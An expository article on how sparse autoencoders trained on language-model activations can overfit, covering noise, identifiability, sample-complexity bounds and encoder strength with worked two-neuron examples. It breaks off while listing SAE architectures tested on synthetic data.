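# Overfitting in expressive sparse autoencoders, and how to validate their dictionaries

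## Sparse autoencoders, expressiveness and the meanings of overfitting

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something the larger network represents, such as Arabic script or computer code. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its parts. A longer list of directions, or a better procedure for choosing among them, usually gives a closer fit. But the extra fit may come from structure that the larger network never uses. Researchers often call this overfitting, though they also use the word for several other problems.

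Each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the text it processes. Inspecting activations one neuron at a time works poorly because many neurons respond to unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

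Superposition is one proposed explanation. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap and few features are active at once. The overlap causes interference, because a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active. Sparsity makes this interference manageable. Suppose two features share one dimension, one on the positive half of the line and the other on the negative half. As long as they rarely occur together, a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, can recover each of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that recovery in such a case becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance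 unexplained.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a code $f(x)$ with one number for each latent, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary, one direction per latent, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over the training activations,

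$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in the code, so every active latent increases the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Each dictionary direction has length one. Without that constraint, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its codes and lengthening its directions, without making the codes any sparser.

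In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tied the encoder and decoder weights, so that the same direction both detects a latent and rebuilds its contribution. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ and found that where several latents had similar dictionary directions, training tilted their encoder weights away from one another, which reduced crosstalk.

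A layer with two neurons and an SAE with three latents is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the dictionary directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let the encoder use the same three directions, with offsets of −1.4, −1.6 and −0.1, and set $b_d$ to zero. For the activation $x = (1.3, 1.5)$ the encoder computes:

- latent 1: 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0
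- latent 2: 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, which also becomes 0
- latent 3: (0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5) − 0.1 = 1.88

The decoder returns 1.88 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.13, 1.50), so one active latent accounts for most of the activation. The squared error is 0.030. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.188, and the total loss is 0.218.

Suppose the activation is actually twice the third direction, which is (1.2, 1.6), plus a small disturbance of (0.1, −0.1). The SAE above has found the right latent and ignored most of the disturbance, but a more expressive SAE may not.

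### Four ways to make an SAE more expressive

The most familiar way is to add latents. In the example, a fourth latent with the direction (0.655, 0.756) could reconstruct the activation exactly on its own, because the activation, including the disturbance, lies along that direction. In practice, only some extra latents expand what the dictionary can describe. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* sorts the latents of a larger SAE into those that add information missing from a smaller one and those that more sparsely represent information the smaller one already had.

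A second SAE of the same width may use more latents at a time. Its designer can lower $\lambda$ or replace the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in the code. Either choice can raise L0, the average number of latents active on one input. In the example, two active latents can again reconstruct the input exactly, as $1.875\,d_3 + 0.175\,d_1$.

The encoder can also become stronger while the dictionary and L0 stay the same. A standard encoder computes one weighted sum per latent and applies a threshold to it. It cannot first determine that latent 3 explains most of the activation and then recalculate how much is left for latent 1. An encoder with several layers can learn to make such corrections.

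At the far end of the range, there is no trained encoder, and an algorithm searches for the best code separately for each activation, usually in many small steps. Classical dictionary learning works this way, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, but a new search for every input takes too much computation to be practical for modern language models. An SAE replaces the search with a trained encoder, which Bricken and colleagues describe as an amortised, linear approximation to stronger sparse coding algorithms. In the example, the code with the lowest possible loss is about (0.14, 0, 1.84), with a loss of 0.202, while the code that the encoder returned has a loss of 0.218. The difference between the two codes is the amortisation gap. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that this gap is a general limitation, because inferring sparse codes with a trained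 encoder is hard even when the dictionary is fixed and known, and the nearly linear encoder of a typical SAE is probably too weak to learn the usual solutions.

Closing the gap does not always help identify the features that produced an activation. Here the search lowered the loss by switching on latent 1, which had no part in producing the activation. If the activation had instead consisted of 1.875 of $d_3$ and 0.175 of $d_1$, switching on latent 1 would have been correct, and the weaker encoder would have missed a real feature. The vector is (1.3, 1.5) in both cases, so neither the vector nor the loss can distinguish them.

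### What "noise" means in a deterministic network

The disturbance can be called noise, but the word needs some care because in most of statistics noise comes from imperfect measurement or chance. A researcher recording a network's activations has neither problem, since the same text run through the same network gives the same numbers each time, apart from rounding and any randomness the designers deliberately left on.

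Researchers use the word "noise" for different things. Some of it is interference between overlapping features, and some is a by-product of earlier computation that remains in the activations but isn't used later. The word can also cover whatever a sparse dictionary fails to describe, which depends on the method of description as much as on the network. Shi and colleagues label the remainder in their own model of activations "unmodeled structure or noise".

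Here, activation noise means variation in the activations that later layers do not use, including interference. Suppose the next layer in the example depends only on the sum of the two neurons. The sum is 2.8 with or without the disturbance, so the disturbance changes nothing the network computes afterwards. Interference fits this definition slightly less neatly, since some of it can reach the output. It still counts as noise because it enters as an error in the value of some other feature, and the network's computation does not rely on it.

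Under this definition, what counts as noise depends on the later layers. An SAE trained only on activations has no information about those layers, so it has no basis for separating noise from signal. Noise in this sense can also be perfectly regular. For example, the disturbance might appear on every French sentence and no others.

Poor reconstruction does not show that the missing part is noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* discusses a finding by Gao and colleagues (2024) that reconstruction error falls with width along a power law towards a constant greater than zero. They speculated that activations contain components, such as something like Gaussian noise, with a denser structure than SAE latents can capture. But if later layers use a dense component, it is signal that the SAE has missed.

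### Four problems called overfitting

The textbook meaning is statistical overfitting, in which the autoencoder fits its training activations better than fresh activations from the same source. The latent at (0.655, 0.756) would be an example if training had aimed it at one particular activation. A new activation with the same feature but a different disturbance would point elsewhere, and the latent would reconstruct it less accurately. The standard check is to set some activations aside, train on the rest and compare the reconstruction errors on the two sets. Held-out reconstruction can reveal statistical overfitting, but none of the three problems below.

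An SAE may fit real regularities that the network does not use. If the disturbance accompanies every French sentence, a latent devoted to it will reduce reconstruction error on both training and held-out French sentences. Someone who inspects the latent will find that it responds reliably to French and may conclude that the network computes with a "French" feature at this point, even though the next layer cancels the disturbance completely. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that, because the SAE is trained only on activations, its latents could represent "structure in the training data alone, without any relevance to the network's function". Shi and colleagues likewise warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. Ruling out an unused feature requires evidence about what later layers do.

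Several dictionaries may also fit the activations equally well, so that the data and the training objective do not identify a single one. This is called a failure of identifiability. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford, the latents are not uniquely determined even with zero reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity. Proofs of uniqueness require conditions on the dictionary, such as little overlap between any two directions, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that whether SAEs satisfy these conditions is poorly understood.

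Bricken and colleagues found an example of this with the word "the". Their dictionaries contained separate latents for "the" in physics, "the" in mathematics and many other contexts. A latent for "the" and another for physics could describe the same activations as the latent for "the" in physics. The separate latents give a sparser code, so training with a sparsity penalty may produce them whether or not the network represents these combinations as single units. Bricken and colleagues thought that the network probably did represent some of them that way, because that would allow sharper predictions of the next word. Both descriptions could reconstruct activations on new text equally well.

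The number of latents raises the same difficulty. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), an informal collection of research notes, several of the same researchers asked how to tell whether a dictionary was large enough to include every feature but not so large that it split some of them into pieces. They proposed choosing the factorisation that takes the least information to write down, counting both the dictionary and the codes. On synthetic data, this method found the correct number of latents. By October the team had tried it on their language model and reported that the information measure did not generally track either sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed. Some runs with hundreds of latents active at once scored better than much sparser ones.

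Chance matches arise from the search that follows training. Suppose a researcher labels 16 texts as sarcastic or sincere and looks for a latent that is active on exactly the sarcastic ones. If latents fired like independent coin tosses, each would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of agreeing with all 16 labels, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents would contain two perfect matches on average by chance alone. Real latents fire rarely, and often fire together, so this calculation is only an illustration, but the risk does grow with the number of latents. Reconstruction error does not measure this risk, because it does not depend on how latents are labelled. Researchers can guard against chance matches by testing the chosen latent on new labelled texts, or by using enough examples from the start that luck cannot explain the match. Bricken and colleagues used about 40 million tokens to compare a latent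 for Arabic script with an automatic score for such text.

### The origin of the worry

*Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in October 2023, did much to establish SAEs as a method, and its introduction gives overfitting as a reason for choosing them. The team had earlier set out three strategies for dealing with superposition: building models without it, applying dictionary learning to models that have it, or combining the two. They reported that the first strategy had not worked and that standard dictionary learning methods "had significant issues with overfitting", so they turned to the SAE, which they called a weak dictionary learning algorithm.

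The remark about overfitting appears only once, and the paper supports it with no experiment or measurement. In the contributions statement, Bricken and colleagues mention early trials of traditional methods and SAEs on toy problems and on small models of handwritten digits. They say these trials "clarified challenges with traditional dictionary learning", but they give no results there. They also don't say which kind of overfitting they had seen.

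The two reasons they give later in the paper are a partial guide. One is that an SAE can train on very large datasets. The other is a concern that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. No amount of fresh data would settle that second concern, because it is about structure the network does not use. Statistical overfitting could still have contributed, since a method that scales badly has to use fewer activations, but this is a guess. The May notes had already leaned towards SAEs in the hope of finding only true features, but reported that SAEs were more fragile and more sensitive to their settings than full dictionary learning.

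The October experiment left relatively little room for statistical overfitting. The team trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens, then collected activations from its 512 neurons on 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, for a total of 10 billion activation vectors. Each SAE trained on just over 8 billion of these, with no repeats. The SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and even the widest had about 62,500 training activations per latent. The researchers found that sampling without repeats was important for good results and that more data made the latents subjectively "sharper". Both findings are what one would expect if smaller or repetitive datasets caused some overfitting.

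But averages hide the rare latents. A latent that fires once in a million tokens is active on only about 8,000 of those 8 billion vectors, and some of those come from the same passages. In the 4,096-latent dictionary the team studied most closely, 292 latents fired less often than that and 168 never fired on 100 million examples. Almost none of the very rare latents were interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues suspected they were artefacts of SAE training.

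Choosing a weak method also limited expressiveness in only one respect. The encoder was a single linear layer with a threshold, but the widest dictionary had 256 times as many latents as the network layer had neurons, and a weak encoder does not prevent so large a dictionary from fitting structure that the network does not use. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had no good test for this. They had looked for a single metric that would serve SAEs as test loss serves other machine learning models, and had found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on reconstruction error, how often latents fired, toy models with known answers, and reading the latents to see whether they made sense.

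## What theory says about noise, sample size and uniqueness

Part of the improvement in fit from a wider dictionary occurs even when the activations have no structure. Suppose each activation is pure noise, a random vector in $d$ dimensions that is equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose also that the dictionary holds $m$ unit directions drawn at random, and that the code may use only one at a time. Increasing $m$ still improves the fit, even though the directions are meaningless.

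When one direction rebuilds an activation with the best possible coefficient, it accounts for a share of the squared length equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two. In many dimensions this cosine behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/d$. A direction chosen in advance therefore captures at most $1/d$ of the noise on average, or 0.2% for $d = 512$. But the code can pick the best of $m$ directions, and the largest of $m$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$. The best direction therefore captures about

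$$\frac{2 \ln m}{d}$$

of the variance. In the 512 dimensions that Bricken and colleagues worked with, this comes to about 3.2% for 4,096 latents and 4.6% for 131,072.

The formula keeps only the leading term, and it assumes that $m$ is large while $\ln m$ is small compared with $d$. At these sizes it gives somewhat high values; the exact distribution of the angles gives about 2.6% and 3.8%. Both calculations show a rise with width, of a little over one percentage point for a dictionary 32 times as wide.

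This gain also appears on held-out data, because the directions were chosen at random and not fitted to any of the noise vectors. The wider dictionary does better simply because it leaves smaller gaps between directions. If held-out explained variance rises by a point after an SAE is widened, that rise by itself doesn't show that the new latents describe anything.

Real activations may allow larger gains than this. A code with several active latents captures more noise, because each additional latent can capture a similar, slightly smaller share of what remains. Noise is also easier to fit when it spans fewer dimensions. If the noise and the dictionary both lay in the same 50 dimensions, the best of 4,096 directions would capture roughly a quarter of the noise.

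The sparsity penalty can keep some noise from activating latents. Under the loss given earlier, a latent acting alone activates only when the activation's projection onto the latent's direction exceeds $\lambda/2$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension, its largest projection onto $m$ random directions is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$, which is 4.1σ for 4,096 latents and 4.9σ for 131,072. A penalty just large enough to suppress the noise in a narrow SAE will therefore let some through in a wider one. Raising $\lambda$ to compensate also suppresses any real feature whose projection falls below the new threshold. An SAE that always keeps a fixed number of latents active has no such threshold and will activate that many even on pure noise.

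### How many activations a dictionary needs

Statistical overfitting is a separate problem, and it seems unlikely at first in the large SAEs. A dictionary of 131,072 latents on 512 dimensions has about 134 million weights across its encoder and decoder. The 8 billion activations in the training run contain about 4.1 trillion numbers, or about 30,000 per weight.

That ratio overstates the evidence behind a rare latent, which is trained only on the activations that switch it on. The latent that fires once per million inputs has about 8,000 examples in that run, but in a run of 10 million it would have only 10 from which to fit 512 encoder weights and 512 decoder weights.

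To estimate the size of this effect in a simple model, suppose each example is the latent's true direction plus independent noise of the same total size, and training sets the decoder direction to the average of the examples. The true direction would account for 50% of an example's squared length. With 10 examples, the averaged direction accounts for about 55% on the examples it came from and 45% on new ones, because the average includes a tenth of each training example's noise. With 8,000 examples, the gap is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

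The usual check, which compares average training and held-out error, would miss overfitting in rare latents. A ten-point gap between the two errors on one activation in a million changes the average gap by only 0.00001 of a point, so the averages can agree closely even when many rare latents overfit their few examples. To detect the problem, a researcher has to compare the two errors separately for each latent, on the inputs where it fires.

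For the average itself there are proofs. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, asked how much worse a dictionary can do on fresh data than on the data that produced it. They take $N$ activations drawn independently from one fixed source, each scaled to length one, and allow codes whose entries have sizes adding up to at most $c$. The error is the distance between an activation and its best reconstruction under that limit. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, every dictionary $D$ of $m$ unit directions satisfies

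$$E(D) \le E_N(D) + \sqrt{\frac{d\,m \ln(4c\sqrt{N})}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{t}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{4}{N}},$$

where $E_N(D)$ is the average error on the sample and $E(D)$ is the expected error on new activations.

The bound depends on $d\,m$, the number of weights in the dictionary, because the proof counts the dictionaries in a finite grid. Moving the directions slightly changes the error only slightly, so a grid of at most $(4c/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ dictionaries is enough to approximate every dictionary's error to within $\varepsilon$. A standard inequality limits how far sample error and true error can differ for any one dictionary in the grid, and the proof then adjusts that limit to hold for all of them at once. Because the final bound holds for every dictionary, it applies whichever algorithm found the dictionary. Vainsencher and colleagues wanted this generality because no known algorithm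 was sure to find the best dictionary for a given sample. The later paper *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (2013) gives a bound of order $\sqrt{\ln N / N}$ that again holds for all dictionaries and also covers related methods.

With $c = 10$ and 8 billion activations, the main term is about 0.04 for 4,096 latents and 0.25 for 131,072. An empty code has an error of 1 on this scale, so 0.04 is a fairly good guarantee and 0.25 a weak one. With 10 million activations, the term exceeds 1 for both widths, so the bound guarantees nothing. Such bounds allow for the worst case, and the actual gap is usually much smaller. However, the theorem assumes independent draws, and the activations that Bricken and colleagues used were not independent, since many came from the same passage.

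Many SAEs limit the number of active latents but not the total size of the code. For codes with at most $k$ active latents, Vainsencher and colleagues prove a similar bound, provided that the absolute cosines between any direction and any $k-1$ others add up to less than 1. Among 131,072 random directions in 512 dimensions, a typical direction has an absolute cosine of nearly 0.2 with each of about six others, so the condition fails for codes with about seven active latents. A dictionary with near-duplicate directions will fail it with fewer active latents.

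Both bounds assume the best possible code for each activation, so they leave out any error from a trained encoder. They also concern only averages, on which rare latents have little effect. A dictionary that fits noise equally well on training and new activations satisfies both bounds, because they limit only the gap between the two errors, which is then zero.

### When sparse data fix a dictionary

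A model can learn the wrong directions and still have a small gap between training and held-out error, and noise makes this more likely when the dictionary has more latents than it needs. *Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies dictionaries larger than the one that generated the data. Earlier theory for this case had assumed no noise. The paper proves that with noise, minimising the standard objective can fail to recover the true directions, however strong the signal is.

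The two-neuron example suggests why. A spare latent can point along a true direction plus a common disturbance, and a cluster of such latents around $d_3$ could cover many of the disturbances that occur with it. Strengthening the feature does not shrink these disturbances, so fitting them still reduces reconstruction error.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a masking objective, which hides part of each data vector and scores the dictionary on how well it predicts the hidden part. They prove that, for a large class of data, recovering the true dictionary becomes optimal under this objective as the signal grows. Masking helps when noise in the visible part doesn't help predict noise in the hidden part. It would help less against a disturbance with a regular pattern, such as the one that appeared on every French sentence, because the visible part of the pattern predicts the hidden part.

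Even without noise, the dictionary is unique only if it gives each activation only one possible sparse code and the activations vary enough that no other dictionary fits them.

Codes with $k$ active latents are unique if no combination of at most $2k$ directions, with nonzero weights, adds up to zero. If two different codes rebuilt the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave such a combination. In the two-neuron example, codes are unique for $k = 1$ because no two of the three directions lie on the same line, but not for $k = 2$, because any two of them can build any vector in the plane.

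Activations are never rebuilt exactly, so theorists ask for something stronger than the absence of perfect cancellation. The restricted isometry property requires that a sparse code and the vector it builds have nearly the same length:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code $z$ and some small $\delta$. Nobody can check this directly in a large dictionary. With 4,096 latents and $k = 40$, there are about $10^{170}$ sets of 80 directions to test.

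*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* replaces this with a condition on the sets that actually occur. It takes two independent activations, pools the latents that are active on either, and requires near-equal lengths only for codes built from such pools. The data must then meet two further assumptions:

- Any latent must sometimes be the only one that two activations share, and no two latents may always occur together. If two directions always appeared as a pair, the data would reveal the plane they span without showing where in that plane each direction lies.
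- When a given set of $k$ latents is active, their strengths must vary in all $k$ dimensions. If two strengths always kept the same ratio, one direction could replace both.

Suppose two SAEs meet all these conditions and each has a squared error below $\varepsilon$ on almost every activation. The paper proves that their dictionaries and codes then agree, up to the order and sign of the latents, within margins that shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

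It is unclear how much the theorem guarantees for a real SAE. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the SAEs in the paper had average squared errors between 0.15 and 0.18, with inputs scaled to length one. These errors are not close to the limit in which the margins vanish. The theorem also concerns the error on almost every activation, which is harder to keep low than the average.

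Researchers can at least estimate the length condition. The paper's measure takes the factors by which a set of directions stretches or shrinks squared lengths, and averages their squared deviations from 1. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the result would be about 0.10. A standard SAE on Pythia scored 0.18, so its directions interfered more than random ones would. A version trained with a penalty on this interference scored 0.11.

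After a conference accepted the paper, the researchers began to formalise its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. It required one varied batch of codes for each active set, but the proof needs a varied batch among activations that also share an active set in the second SAE. The corrected assumption ensures this by requiring the strengths to fill some region of the $k$-dimensional space with at least a minimum density.

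An impossibility theorem in the same paper shows that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes. For any $k$ from 2 up to the number of dimensions, and any dictionary size of at least $k+2$, it constructs a dictionary of unit directions for which no continuous encoder is unique. If one continuous encoder uses at most $k$ latents and reconstructs the data to within some tolerance, another meets the same limit and tolerance with the same dictionary but activates different latents on some inputs. The theorem requires the data to make some use of the two dimensions where the ambiguity lies.

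For $k = 2$, the construction is two-dimensional. The dictionary contains the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two tilted directions, such as (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the two axes, and it is also 0.745 times the sum of the tilted directions. An encoder could use either pair for the whole plane. In higher dimensions, the proof adds $k - 2$ more axes that both codes share.

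The theorem shows only that some dictionary has this property, and the one in the proof keeps all its directions inside a single $k$-dimensional space. With $k = 40$ and 768-dimensional activations, such a dictionary would usually reconstruct very poorly, so training is unlikely to produce it. Some of the alternative codes also need negative entries, which a ReLU cannot output. The theorem restricts the number of active latents but not the size of the code. A penalty on size would be lower for the tilted pair in the example (1.49) than for the axes (2). The paper acknowledges that the underlying fact is well known in sparse coding, but its abstract goes further than the theorem when it describes SAEs as theoretically "highly unstable". Experiments are needed to measure how often separately trained SAEs disagree.

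Even a full uniqueness theorem of this type would not explain why independently trained SAEs agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* defines identifiability as this agreement because nobody knows a language model's true features. Two runs might agree because the network has certain features, or because the training objective leads to the same description of the data whatever the network does.

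### What the objective prefers

Dorrell (2026) works out some of those preferences in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. He studies the usual loss, squared error plus a penalty on code size, but uses the best code for each activation instead of an encoder's output. He then asks what must be true of any dictionary that no small change could improve.

One of his conditions links the angle between two dictionary directions to the times when their latents fire. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the strengths of two latents, let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions, and let $\bar{z}_2$ be the average of $z_2$. If the second latent is sometimes off, the pair can be part of an optimal dictionary only if

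$$-\cos\theta \;\text{ lies within the range of }\; \frac{z_2 - \bar{z}_2}{\bar{z}_2} \;\text{ over inputs where } z_1 = 0.$$

The fraction equals −1 when the second latent is off and reaches 1 when it fires at twice its average. If both cases occur while the first latent is off, the range includes every possible cosine, so the pair passes at any angle. Sparse, unrelated features pass easily because a latent that is usually off has a low average and fires at many times that average.

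Nested features fail the condition. Suppose the first latent stands for dogs and the second for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then holds only if the cosine is 1, which would make the two directions identical.

The failure occurs because it lowers the penalty without worsening the reconstruction. If a network represents "dog" with one unit direction and adds a perpendicular unit direction for labradors, a dictionary with exactly these directions needs two active latents for a labrador, and their strengths add up to 2. If the labrador latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct a labrador equally well by itself, at a strength of 1.41. The "dog" latent then stays off for labradors but fires for all other dogs, which researchers call feature absorption. In a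 wider dictionary, one latent per breed may replace the general latent entirely, which they call feature splitting. Dorrell treats both as ways of turning nested features into mutually exclusive ones.

So the true directions in this example are not the optimum, even with no noise, unlimited data and perfect codes. An SAE with separate latents for each breed and none for dogs in general is weak evidence that the network lacks a general "dog" feature.

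Features that the dictionary leaves out can also distort it. If a dictionary has room for "dog" but not for "labrador", the best "dog" direction leans towards the missing labrador direction, even when the two are perpendicular in the network. An omitted feature that varies freely while the other latents are off doesn't cause this distortion. Dorrell also shows that a single quantity that is active on more than half of all inputs can appear as two latents with opposite directions, because the codes can't be negative. The number of latents is then an unreliable count of features.

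He also considers a dictionary that grows without limit. Whenever two latents with different directions reconstruct an activation together, a single latent pointing along their sum could do so at a lower total strength, since two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. With enough latents, then, one optimal solution gives every activation its own latent. Fewer latents are enough if several activations lie on the same ray from the decoder's offset, because they can share one, and activations close enough to the offset need none. Vainsencher and colleagues mention the extreme of one dictionary element per data point as an obvious way to fit a sample perfectly and do badly on new data.

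The widest SAE of Bricken and colleagues had tens of thousands of training activations per latent, so it was far from this limit. But the limit does imply that the best achievable loss doesn't stop improving once the SAE has a latent for every feature. In noisy data almost every activation lies on its own ray, so another latent can lower that loss as long as some residual is longer than the penalty's threshold.

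Dorrell checked his condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. On the kind of text used in training, he found no violations among 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test, about 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on code. This is consistent with training having pushed the latents towards the pattern that the objective prefers on that particular text. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so meeting them does not prove that the dictionary was optimal. They also describe idealised dictionary learning, and a trained encoder may add its own distortions.

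### Can an encoder be too strong?

Dorrell's analysis assumes perfect codes, but researchers disagree about whether an encoder should aim for them. Bricken and colleagues worried that an iterative method might be "too strong" and outdo the network itself at picking features out of superposition. They argued that a network with a fixed amount of computation is certainly not doing exact sparse recovery, because that problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. They also argued that an SAE should be about as good as the network at picking out features, because it resembles a language model's MLP layers, which also compute weighted sums and apply a simple nonlinear function.

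Neither reason is conclusive. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Fairly simple algorithms recover sparse codes efficiently when the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, so a network might manage many ordinary cases. The resemblance to an MLP layer also fits their own experiment poorly. They trained SAEs on the neurons of a one-layer transformer, whose activations pass only through linear maps and a normalisation step before the final softmax. Nothing later in that network could apply even the SAE's own threshold to a latent. A deep network has the opposite problem, because its many remaining layers can together compute more than one MLP layer can.

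O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue for stronger encoders. They prove that the standard encoder, one linear map followed by a ReLU, cannot recover every sparse code exactly, whatever its weights and even when the dictionary is correct. They assume that an activation is a sum of feature directions with at most $K$ features active, where $K$ is at least 2. They also assume that there are more features than dimensions, but that the features are few enough and overlap little enough for sparse recovery to be possible in principle.

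The proof considers features one at a time and then in pairs. When feature $i$ alone is active, latent $i$ must return that feature's strength. When feature $j$ alone is active, latent $i$ must return zero, so its weighted sum has to be zero or negative. When both are active, the weighted sum is the strength of feature $i$ plus the contribution of feature $j$, because the sum is linear. The output is exact only if that contribution is zero, which rules out the negative values that the ReLU would set to zero when feature $j$ is active alone.

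Each latent's encoder weights must therefore be perpendicular to the direction of every other feature but not to its own. In $d$ dimensions at most $d$ features can meet this requirement, and superposition means having more than $d$. The two-neuron example makes the conflict easy to see. Latent 1 would need encoder weights perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$. These two directions span the plane, so the weights would have to be zero, and latent 1 would never fire at all. (No method could recover every two-latent code in that example, because the codes are not unique, so it illustrates only the encoder's part of the problem.)

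The proof leaves out the encoder's offsets, but O'Neill and colleagues state that the result also holds with offsets included. An offset can't restore exact recovery because it shifts the returned strength by the same amount whether the feature is strong or weak.

O'Neill and colleagues limit the theorem to exact recovery of every allowed code in a single pass, including codes that an adversary might choose. Earlier work had proved that a one-layer encoder can find the active latents with high probability when the codes are random and the weights start close to the true dictionary. Both results can hold because an encoder may succeed on most inputs and still fail on some. The theorem does not cover encoders that refine their answer over several steps or have several layers, because their output no longer depends on a single linear map.

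How often the simple encoder fails depends largely on how many latents are active. Suppose $k$ random directions are active at equal strength, and the encoder measures each latent along its own dictionary direction. An inactive latent picks up interference with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ times that strength. Over $m$ latents the largest false response is then about $\sqrt{2k \ln m / d}$, and it matches a true response when

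$$k \approx \frac{d}{2 \ln m}.$$

In 512 dimensions, this is 31 active latents for a dictionary of 4,096 and 22 for one of 131,072. Well below these numbers, a threshold can separate active latents from inactive ones almost every time, although the estimated strengths will be slightly off. Near or above them, errors become common, and a method that subtracts what it has already explained has a clear advantage. These numbers are only rough guides, because a trained encoder can adjust its weights to reduce the interference, and real features overlap more than random directions and differ in strength.

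The formula is the reciprocal of the one for pure noise because both depend on how well the best of $m$ unrelated directions matches a vector by chance. A wider dictionary therefore makes noise easier to fit and makes it harder for a simple encoder to tell which latents are really active.

Bricken and colleagues questioned whether the network can access everything that a stronger encoder finds. The theorem doesn't address that question. It shows that a simple encoder misses codes that were truly there, in data built from a known dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a simple encoder seems too restrictive, because a transformer's activations come out of many rounds of attention and MLP computation. But that computation happens before the activations, and what the network can access afterwards depends on the layers that follow. O'Neill and colleagues also report experiments on synthetic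 data and higher interpretability scores for a stronger encoder on GPT-2. These results bear on whether such encoders find true or readable features, not on whether the network uses them.

If anything, the theorem gives the original worry some support. A neuron in the next MLP layer also takes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function, so a single layer of such neurons is limited in much the same way as the SAE's encoder. The next layer therefore probably can't fully separate codes that only an iterative method can recover. The features can still be accessible, because later layers may refine the separation in several steps, and a network can use a feature without isolating it, for example by adding a small contribution from its direction to the score of a particular word.

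Even perfect recovery would not show whether the recovered features affect what the network does next. In the two-neuron example, an ideal encoder might correctly identify $d_1$ as active in (1.3, 1.5). But if the next layer depends only on the sum of the two neurons, the presence of $d_1$ makes no difference to later computation, because (1.2, 1.6) has the same sum and contains no $d_1$.

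## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE has found them. They can if they train the SAE on artificial activations made from features they chose themselves. They first choose a set of directions to serve as the features. To make each example, they pick a few of these directions at random, scale each by a random strength, and add the results. They train the SAE on these sums alone, then compare its dictionary with the original directions.

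The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each true direction, a researcher can take the highest cosine with any latent and count the feature as recovered if that cosine exceeds a cutoff such as 0.8. A stricter method pairs each latent with at most one feature, so that no latent counts as a match for several, and averages the cosines over the pairs. Researchers must check the codes separately, for example by correlating each latent's strength with its feature's strength, because an SAE can learn the right directions and still activate the latents on the wrong examples.

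With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, the best match for a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.34. An average of 0.4 is therefore not far above chance, though a cutoff of 0.8 is.

### Good reconstruction without the features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 of them active on each example. The features fired independently, and there was no added noise. The SAEs had the correct number of latents, 3,200, and the correct L0, 20. There were four architectures, which differ mainly in how they choose or train the active latents:

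- TopK keeps the 20 largest entries in each code.
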